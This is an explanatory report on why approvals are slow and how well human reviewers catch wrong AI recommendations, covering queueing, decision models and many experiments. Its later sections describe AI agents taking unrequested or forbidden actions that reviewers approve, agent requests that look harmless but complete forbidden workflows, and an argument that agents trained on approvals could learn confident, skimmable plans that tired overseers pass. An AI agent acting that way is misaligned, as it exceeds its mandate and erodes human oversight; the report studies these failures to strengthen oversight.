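Real queues differ from this model because invoices may all arrive on Monday morning, and reviewers have meetings and holidays. The exact figures won't apply to a particular office, but waiting times in queues generally rise steeply as a reviewer approaches full capacity.

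### Typical cases and long tails

Even in the stable queue, with six-minute checks, 5% of invoices take more than three hours to get a decision and 1% take more than four and a half, while half take 42 minutes or less. The slow invoices differ from the rest only in that they happened to arrive at a bad time. A few very slow approvals are therefore weak evidence that a reviewer is avoiding something.

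An average can also hide different problems. Two departments could each approve 100 invoices with an average delay of 16 working hours. In one, every invoice takes 16 hours. In the other, 90 take an hour and ten take 151 hours, or nearly four working weeks. The median, which is the delay of the middle invoice when they are ranked from fastest to slowest, is 16 hours in the first department and one hour in the second. Whatever is slowing the first department affects every invoice, so it may be a shortage of staff or a rule that managers sign only every other day. In the second department, reading the ten slow files is the obvious way to look for the cause.

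Fraunhofer FIT, a German research institute, analysed insurance claims and found a pattern like the second department's. Most claims took less than half a workday, but some took up to two months. Claims that required a change to the insurance policy took five times as long as the others. The institute attributed the inefficiency to staff carrying out steps one after another and to uneven staffing across branches, which are problems of workload and design.

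Organisations should also report the age of cases that are still open. Averages and medians usually cover only completed approvals, so a reviewer who decides the easy cases in an hour and never decides the hard ones appears very fast. The request that went unanswered for 83 days in the WISeR programme would not have counted towards such an average until somebody answered it.

### Why slow decisions can be less accurate

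A company that measures checking time separately from everything else may find that its reviewers make more mistakes on the invoices they examine for longest. Research on how people make simple choices suggests that the company could be seriously wrong to conclude from this that long checks are a waste of time.

Evidence-accumulation models treat a decision as a process of gathering unreliable clues until they point clearly enough in one direction. In the most common version, the drift-diffusion model, each clue moves a running total up or down. The total drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate δ, which is high when the evidence is clear and low when it is confusing. Random noise, measured by α, pushes it about. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary, b, on either side of zero. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing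 of Choices*, show that the odds of being right are then:

e^(δb/α²)

Time doesn't appear in the formula, so if the boundary stays the same throughout, quick and slow decisions about the same file are equally accurate. For example, an invented reviewer has α = 1 and b = 2, and one unit of time is ten minutes.

| Type of file | Drift (δ) | Average time to decide | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
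| Clear | 2 | 10 minutes | 98% |
| Confusing | 0.5 | 18 minutes | 73% |

If the company puts both types into one log, its slow decisions will be less accurate than its quick ones, because more of the slow ones concern confusing files. This is a selection effect, since the reviewer spends longest on the cases anyone would find hardest.

On the same file, however, more time makes the reviewer more accurate. If the company made the reviewer stop after five minutes on a confusing file and choose whichever answer looked better, the reviewer would be right 60% of the time, compared with 69% after 20 minutes and 81% after an hour. A time limit based on the log would therefore cause more mistakes on the confusing files. A reviewer who is free to choose when to stop gets 73% right in an average of 18 minutes, better than the 69% from a fixed 20 minutes, because they can stop early when the evidence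 is strong and continue when it is not.

Fudenberg and colleagues ask when a sensible person would stop weighing the evidence and choose between two options. Their decision-maker doesn't know in advance how much better one option is than the other. If the evidence is still balanced after a long time, the two options are probably about equally good, so it makes sense to decide on weaker evidence. The amount of evidence needed to decide therefore shrinks towards zero as time passes. Across many decisions, slower ones are less accurate on average, even though extra time always provides more information.

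This result depends on the person having accurate expectations about the mix of cases and valuing every extra minute equally. If that value can change in any way, almost any relationship between speed and accuracy is consistent with sensible behaviour. The result also applies only within one type of decision. People reasonably spend longer choosing between houses than between lunches, so a company that pools routine invoices with multimillion-dollar contracts shouldn't expect the same pattern.

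Time pressure can reverse the relationship between speed and accuracy. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the work, cites experiments in which slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when people earned rewards for speed. Reviewers under a deadline may therefore behave differently from those who can take their time. Studies of real deadlines can help show whether they do.

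These models are based on laboratory choices that took a few seconds. When someone deliberates for a long time over two snacks, the snacks are probably about equally appealing, so choosing the wrong one matters little. An invoice, however, can be hard to judge because the documents are poor, and paying a false one still costs $5,000. A reviewer who gives up on such an invoice because it has already taken too long may be making an expensive mistake.

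Quick decisions are ambiguous too. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) finds that in a model of this kind, decision time first rises and then falls as problems become more complex. People decide simple cases quickly because the answer is clear, and extremely complex ones quickly because further study isn't worth the effort. More able people decide faster than others in simple cases but more slowly in very complex ones. A three-minute approval could therefore mean that the file was easy or that the reviewer thought it too complex to be worth studying further, and a slow reviewer may be the most able one.

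Gonçalves proposes measuring difficulty differently, by offering people a tiny extra payment for choosing one of the options. The payment changes more decisions when the problem is complex, since people are less sure which option is better. A company could try this in a training exercise, but it would be unwise to pay reviewers for overriding real recommendations.

### Four causes and the patterns they predict

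The four explanations for a slow approval predict different patterns in the records:

| | Unclear authority | Fear of blame | Overload | Careful checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where most of the time goes | Between people | After a reviewer has opened the case | Before anyone opens it | Checking and requests for information |
| Escalations and reassignments | Many, often sideways or back again | Upwards, to someone who can take the blame | Few, mostly to whoever is free | Some, to people with expertise |
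| Checking time | Ordinary, though several people may repeat the check | Several short looks | Ordinary, or shorter as the backlog grows | Long |
| Slowest cases | Those that fall between departments | Those that carry the most personal risk | Those that arrive at busy times | The most difficult |
| Catch rate | Lower if reviewers notice errors but can't stop them | Little or no better for the extra time | Lower if reviewers hurry | Higher than if the same cases got less time |

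Both careful and frightened reviewers can ask for more information. A frightened reviewer may request information they already have, then make the same decision they would have made without asking. An organisation could check how often reviewers changed their decision after getting an answer, but even a useful question will often have a reassuring answer that leaves the decision unchanged.

Difficulty and personal risk are also easy to confuse, because large and unusual cases often involve both. Cases that involve only one can help to distinguish them. For example, a simple invoice from a company owned by the chief executive's brother is easy to check but risky to sign. If approving it takes three weeks, difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

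The catch rate is informative only if the company compares long and short checks of equally difficult files, which usually requires planted errors. Careful reviewers may have a lower catch rate on their slow cases than on their quick ones because, as in evidence-accumulation models, harder cases take longer and lead to more mistakes.

Often several causes operate at once, and their effects don't simply add up. If the single reviewer in the earlier example receives eight invoices an hour and spends six minutes on each check, the average delay is 30 minutes. Raising arrivals to nine an hour adds 30 minutes to the delay, and lengthening checks to six and a half minutes instead adds about 19. Both changes together add 230 minutes. Most of that increase comes from the combination, so it can't be divided into a share due to overload and a share due to careful checking.

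One cause of slow approval can also lead to another. A reviewer who isn't sure that a decision is theirs has more reason to fear the consequences of signing. If frightened reviewers escalate their cases, the manager who receives them becomes overloaded and ends up with the longest queue, even though the manager isn't afraid. Fear of blame can also make reviewers check carefully, in which case the company might want to keep the checks while making the job less frightening.

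### Changes that would separate the causes

Records can make one explanation more plausible than another, but a better test is to change one thing and see whether the delay changes. To test for unclear authority, a company could take a type of invoice that several departments share, randomly pick half the cases, and assign each to one named person with the power to approve or refuse it. The rest would go to a shared inbox as before. The company would have to keep the number of cases per person the same, because otherwise the named reviewers might be faster only because they had less to do.

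Meta ran a similar experiment on its software engineers. Before a change to its code takes effect, another engineer must review and accept it. The author can ask a particular person or a whole team, but a team may be slow to respond because each member assumes that somebody else will do it, which psychologists call the bystander effect. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which randomly divided 12,500 authors into two groups. When an author in one group asked only a team, the system also named one person, chosen at random from the three reviewers it ranked most suitable.

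Naming a reviewer reduced the time in review by 11.6%. That time included waiting and active reviewing, but not the time authors spent reworking their code. The time reviewers spent looking at each change did not differ significantly, so the saving seems to have come mostly from shorter waits. One engineer worried that the named reviewers would neglect their other work, but Rigby and colleagues found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer.

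This is good evidence that people respond sooner when a task is clearly theirs. It is weaker evidence about authority, because every member of the team could already accept the change. Naming a reviewer also makes that person easier to blame, but the delay still fell, so fear of blame can't have been the main obstacle at Meta. A doctor asked to approve a refusal of treatment might react differently. The researchers didn't measure how many faulty changes reviewers caught. Most of the time in review remained after the bystander problem was dealt with.

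Meta also tested whether spreading the work more evenly would help. In a trial with 28,000 authors, the system moved busy experts down its list of suggested reviewers. Time in review did not change significantly, whereas a similar system at Microsoft had reduced it by 14 to 21%. The Meta trial was a weak test of the effect of workload, because it moved less work than its designers had expected. Authors often ignored a suggestion when the less busy person lacked the right experience, and they chose the top suggestion for 20% of changes instead of 30%.

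Other changes would test the other causes:

- For overload, add a reviewer in randomly chosen weeks and leave the rules alone. Queue time should fall sharply, but cases that nobody thinks they own should still drift.
- For fear of blame, promise reviewers that honest mistakes on a random half of cases won't count against them. The riskiest cases should speed up the most.
- For careful checking, give reviewers the same files with different amounts of time and count the planted errors they catch. If the catch rate doesn't rise with time, the longer checks aren't protecting anyone from those errors.

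None of these tests is perfect. Reviewers may not believe a promise about blame, especially if they have seen the company break one. An additional reviewer also gives colleagues someone to ask for advice, which may make them less afraid. Even so, a company would learn more from trying two of these changes than from setting a shorter deadline for everybody.

### Slow approvals and decision rights

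Consultants and software companies often treat slow approval as a sign that an organisation hasn't settled who may decide what. *Decision Latency Is the Next Frontier of AI Value* (2026), an article from the software company Making Sense, describes an AI system that recommends raising some prices for 48 hours while competitors are out of stock. The recommendation goes through finance, revenue operations and regional management, and the last approval arrives a week later, when the opportunity has gone.

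The article argues that such delays are old but have become more noticeable, because five days of approvals seemed reasonable when the analysis took three weeks and seem absurd when it takes seconds. Making Sense attributes the delays to layers of approval, unusual cases that pile up for human review, and departments with different aims that must all agree. It proposes letting small price changes within an agreed range take effect automatically and escalating only the riskier ones.

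The consultancy Deloitte similarly argues in its 2026 report on workplace trends that many organisations are unclear about who has the right to make which decisions, and that AI will probably make the problem worse. Its example is the software company Atlassian, which found that unclear boundaries between AI-led and human-led decisions were creating bottlenecks. Atlassian now regularly reconsiders which routine tasks AI should handle and where people should step in.

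The claim is plausible, and the Meta experiment gives it some support, but these business sources offer little evidence for it. Making Sense sells help with redesigning such processes, and its examples are illustrations without measured delays. The Atlassian account comes from an interview with a former director, and Deloitte gives no figures for approval times before or after the change. Deloitte also cites a 2023 survey by the software company Oracle in which 72% of business leaders said the volume of data and their lack of trust in it had stopped them from making a decision, a problem that clearer decision rights wouldn't solve.

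The main reply to the claim is that some delay is protective, which both companies accept. Making Sense says that compliance reviews and major strategic changes often need careful validation. Deloitte borrows Amazon's distinction between "one-way doors", decisions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and "two-way doors", which people can take quickly because they can reverse them. The price rise is a two-way door, but the opportunity lasts only 48 hours. A week-long review can't protect the company from a bad price, because the opportunity will have passed and the delay will have had the same effect as a refusal. Slow review is much better suited to an irreversible decision that will be just as valuable next month.

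A clear right to decide is of little use without the practical authority to exercise it. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* includes in this authority access to information about the relevant uncertainty and a real chance to alter, limit or refuse the action.

The paper sets out a theory of how qualifications get lost before a recommendation reaches the approver. An analyst might conclude, with only moderate confidence, that one option is best as long as demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. A summary for senior managers might say only that the analysis identified the best option. The conditions have disappeared, even though everyone who shortened the text may have done a reasonable job. The paper calls this loss "qualification attrition" and the result a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between what someone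 would need to know to justify the decision and what the approver can find out, understand and challenge.

An approver in this position can sign without knowing the conditions or send questions back down the chain. The questions take time, and from outside the delay looks like indecision or unclear authority, even when everybody agrees on who decides. Making Sense addresses part of the problem. It says that approvers who took no part in the analysis need more context before they feel comfortable signing, and suggests having AI assemble it. This could help, but another summary could also leave out the same conditions. Length is a poor guide to whether a document makes the important conditions clear, since a long report can bury conditions that a short summary keeps.

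The theory doesn't require a senior manager to inspect every recommendation. Someone can exercise authority in advance by approving limits on what a system may do, as with the agreed price range. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* also warns that endless challenges can prevent a timely decision, and says that organisations should decide beforehand when a challenge is warranted.

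The theory is untested, but the paper proposes ways to test it. Researchers could compare successive drafts of a recommendation to see which conditions survive, then ask approvers to name the main grounds for the decision. They could also keep the analysis the same, vary whether approvers see the conditions, and measure how long approval takes. If approvers who see the conditions ask fewer questions and decide sooner, missing information was part of the reason for the delay. But they might instead take longer, because they now have something worth checking.

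## Experiments on whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations

In an experiment, researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can count both the wrong ones that reviewers catch and the correct ones that reviewers reject. Reviewers catch from under 15% to about 80% of wrong recommendations, depending on how rare the errors are, how well the reviewer knows the subject and what the screen shows.

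### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's Claude Code is an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the developer to approve commands before running them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how well people review these commands. A research vendor supplied 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

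Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, an automated check that tries to block irreversible or destructive actions. It blocked 937 (89%).

The automated check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Testers refused about 15% of the commands the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. A second reviewer is most useful for catching what the first one misses, but these testers did worse on those commands. Asking them to review whatever got past the check would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

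Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the automated check did equally well throughout. This looks like approval fatigue, but tiredness may not be the whole explanation. Someone who has seen 50 harmless commands has good reason to think the next one is harmless too. A break would help a tired tester but not one who had sensibly concluded that checking wasn't worth the effort. The testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may also have differed from the rest, since those who approve everything quickly may be more likely to get that far. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random.

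The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned dangerous commands. This makes the result more believable, because they would presumably have read every prompt with suspicion if they had known. The setting probably made them less careful than they would be at work, since they were using a test environment instead of their own code and had little to lose if a command deleted something. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight share this weakness because they use artificial tasks.

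Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it benefits if its agent can work longer without interruption, and it published the figures a week before making auto mode the default for many customers. More importantly, it doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check refused safe commands in the experiment. Without that figure, the catch rate is hard to interpret, since a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but noted that the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

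The experiment is strong evidence that people who approve long runs of routine requests miss a rare dangerous one. The exact figure of 13.6% probably wouldn't hold for a clinician who sees twenty files a day and could lose their licence for getting one wrong.

### Which errors people miss

In autumn 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to use short personal profiles to predict how other people had done in a maths test. Students could get an estimate from a statistical model or another person (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, Oxford Law Blogs). The two estimates were almost identical, and the researchers told students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

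Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. That share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they made smaller changes when they did, possibly because the profiles behind the largest errors misled the students as well as the model. Predictions that followed the model's advice were slightly less accurate than those that followed a person's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

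In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested more directly which errors people notice. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually chosen the figures. Each worker checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

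Workers caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the accounting rules. In one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. An organisation that tested its reviewers with mistyped digits would measure a high catch rate but learn little about how well they catch harder errors.

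Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, but a larger one wouldn't have taught them the accounting rules. People sceptical of AI were more accurate overall than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures.

### Reviewers who know the subject

Professionals should be better than students and online workers at spotting errors in their own field. In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

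In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors who received suggestions with errors in half their cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received error-free suggestions. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The errors probably lowered scores by more than that in the cases where they appeared, since the average also includes the cases without errors. All the doctors had AI training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

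Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation of breast imaging, also found much less automation bias among doctors with more advanced training.

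Other studies of specialists found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists overseeing a language model usually identified its fabrications, and together they made fewer errors overall. General cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, which excludes any they didn't notice.

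Part of the difference may come from the source of the errors. In the Pakistani trial and the mammogram study, researchers planted the errors. The lung trial used the AI's own mistakes, some of which may have been obvious to a pathologist looking at the tissue. Planted errors can be much more or much less convincing than typical ones, so catch rates for planted errors apply to real work only if those errors resemble the system's own mistakes.

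Professionals can also miss a problem with a whole series of recommendations. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from a fair or a discriminatory AI. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. Someone who sees one applicant at a time may be unable to detect a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

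### Good advice that people reject

Reviewers who distrust an AI can do as much damage as those who defer to it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was wrong in only 32% of those trials (their override accuracy). They overrode 39% of the wrong advice (their catch rate). They were right about 64% of the time overall, compared with 75% if they had accepted everything.

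The experiment compared four ways of displaying the advice. With one display, people rejected 44% of the wrong recommendations and 32% of the right ones. With another, they rejected 35% of the wrong ones and 23% of the right ones. The displays changed how often people followed the AI but didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Specialists also reject good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output too little weight. The AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposed showing the AI's advice only when the clinician is unsure.

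Studies of radiologists provide both the best evidence that reviewers defer too much to AI and good evidence that they defer too little. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The mammogram study measured what happened when the advice was wrong, after ten correct suggestions had encouraged trust. The chest X-ray study measured average accuracy with a capable system. A person can follow advice too often in some cases and too seldom in others, so making reviewers generally more sceptical or more trusting will often replace one kind of error with another.

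### Explanations and cited sources

An explanation could help a reviewer see where a recommendation went wrong, but it can also make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier clinical studies that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. Lay people who saw such explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

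Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied AI answers with citations, which should be easier to check than an AI's account of its own reasoning. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

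The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the AI's help, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one source supported the AI.

| | A source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
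| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

Trusting a supported answer was usually sensible, because the AI was right 93% of the time when most of the physicians who rated its sources found that they supported the answer, and 66% of the time otherwise. But when a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is a small sample, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing sources may have been harder to reject for other reasons.

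Reviewers may benefit more from an outside opinion on whether the AI is right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed ChatGPT suggestions. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general record on a benchmark. For each case, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The plausible range ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be small. It would also disappear in cases where all the models made the same mistake.

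### Deciding first and giving reasons

Recording their own decision before seeing the AI's gives reviewers something to compare it with, which may reduce anchoring, but the evidence is mixed. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they still gave up their own answer about a third of the time. They might have done so more often if they hadn't answered first, but the study had no comparison group that skipped that step.

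In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial that varied whether clinicians or the AI gave their opinion first. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians diagnosed better with the AI than with conventional resources in either order, but clinicians and AI together were not automatically better than the AI alone. If a company's reviewers already decide first, that order alone may not make them independent.

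A milder version makes people wait for the recommendation or ask to see it. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), this reduced overreliance but did not improve overall performance compared with an ordinary display of recommendations and explanations.

Requiring people to write down their reasons had a clearer effect in the experiment in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students in a data science course drafted a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four were sound, and four contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory with made-up references. The 129 students in the main comparison had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a randomly chosen half also had to explain every decision in writing.

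Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted 86% of the sound ones, compared with 81%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They became better at telling good advice from bad, whereas people in many other experiments simply became more negative.

The reasons were often poor. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases such as "worth adding", and some rejected all four flawed suggestions with the same words, "Not really necessary". Requiring a reason may have worked by making students pause, or by making rejection as easy as acceptance, since both needed a sentence. Either way, a written reason is weak evidence that the reviewer understood the problem.

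Whether reviewers must do extra work for every decision or only for overrides seems to matter a great deal. Beck and colleagues required half of their workers to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. This is what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic when overriding takes more work. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors, which would matter most where a wrong approval is worse than a wrong rejection.

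Giving reasons is a form of accountability. In a classic experiment on accountability and automation, published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people carry out a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. People who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those who did not. Accountability for other parts of the task did not help in the same way.

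That last detail fits Anthropic's result, since the testers knew someone was assessing them but had no reason to think it was for spotting dangerous commands. Later evidence also limits the classic finding. Beck and colleagues' accuracy bonus had no effect, and the reasons Tao and colleagues collected show that people asked to justify their decisions can do so with very little thought. Accountability probably helps most when reviewers could find the error if they tried and know they will have to answer for missing it.

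### Whether more time helps

Kornowicz measured time and accuracy together. He showed 375 people in Germany 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median. Accuracy here is a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and the AI alone scored 0.178.

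| What participants saw | Average time per person assessed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 41 seconds | 0.200 |
| AI's estimate only | 41 seconds | 0.173 |
| Evidence for and against, no estimate | 56 seconds | 0.185 |
| Estimate and evidence | 57 seconds | 0.201 |
| Evidence only on request | 52 seconds | 0.230 |

Participants who had access to the evidence took 10 to 16 seconds longer than the others but were not significantly more accurate. The people who did best on average were also the fastest, though the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. Kornowicz notes that in a similar experiment by Le and colleagues, access to the evidence improved decisions without adding time. In that study, people judged house prices from six features instead of incomes from 20, and the display showed some of the evidence by default.

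Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that slower decisions were better. Eighty volunteers reviewed an AI agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless by themselves. For example, the agent might ask to send a file to an approved auditor after filling it with raw invoice data that the user had said not to share.

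| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers who saw the full log took more than twice as long as those who saw a short description, and approved far fewer unsafe requests. The log contained information they needed to spot the problem. Stating the consequence reduced the time again and may have reduced errors, though the effect on errors is uncertain and Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Reviewers apparently spent some of their time on the log working out what had happened, and a better display could save them that time.

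The extra time in the study by Tao and colleagues is harder to interpret, because writing reasons itself takes time. Among students who accepted all eight suggestions, including every flawed one, the median time was 53 seconds without written reasons and 123 seconds with them. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they got wrong.

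None of these experiments varied only the time reviewers had. Beck and colleagues cite one study, by Rastogi and colleagues (2022), which found that people anchor more on an AI's suggestion when time is short. More time seems to help when reviewers have something relevant to examine and know how to judge it.

### Whether AI agents wear reviewers down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually damages the abilities it requires. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention. They also produce plans, logs and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Reviewers do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the skill to judge it. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when training the next system, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

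The paper bases its argument on other people's research, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about repeated requests, at least within one session. The loss of skill takes months or years, and for this claim Mitchell and colleagues rely on studies of other kinds of automation, early research on AI and reports from users. They describe the training loop as a potential problem. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise.

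The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose also vary in how well they have been tested. Experiments give some support to having reviewers decide before they see the advice, and to asking them questions about their reasons, though both have the weaknesses already described. Planted errors can show that attention has lapsed but don't restore it on their own. The paper also recommends breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. These are sensible ideas from research on fatigue and skill, but the paper offers no trial evidence that they help reviewers catch more wrong AI recommendations. Its two original proposals are untested. One is to track whether reviewers stop asking for information as the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident as its reviewer tires.

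Another proposal is to decide in advance what an agent may do, which would save people's attention for the cases that need it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested a version of this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group, which approved or refused each action individually, let through 40% of the unrequested actions and refused about 6% of the necessary ones.

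Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 11, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. This suggests that fatigue was not the main problem, because people with fewer requests to review should then have examined each one more carefully. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. The total time, including setting the rules, was not reliably shorter.

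Yan's experiment is limited evidence against the proposal. Yan added people to the rule-setting group later, without random assignment, and 18 actions may be too few to tire anyone. Some approvals also weren't really mistakes. When the agent asked people in that group about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, everyone it asked agreed, and a user might well be glad of the call. But the experiment does show that people who get fewer requests won't necessarily read them more critically, especially if they postpone the difficult decisions by choosing "ask".

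## Experiments on who is blamed when a decision goes wrong

A reviewer who fears blame has to guess which mistakes other people will punish. To study this, researchers give people different versions of an invented case in which a decision involving AI went badly, and ask who was at fault. Many of the cases concern radiologists, because AI is further along in radiology than elsewhere in medicine, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Real lawsuits are a poor source of data because most end in private settlements and the rest take years.

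### Missing what the AI found

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and other researchers, most of them at Brown University, published a mock-jury study in *NEJM AI*. They asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist sued by a patient or the patient's family. About half read about a missed brain bleed and the rest about a missed lung cancer. According to *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025), participants answered only whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. Answering "no" meant siding with the patient.

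The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had an AI system, whether it had flagged the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often it was wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient:

| What participants read about the AI | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
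|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

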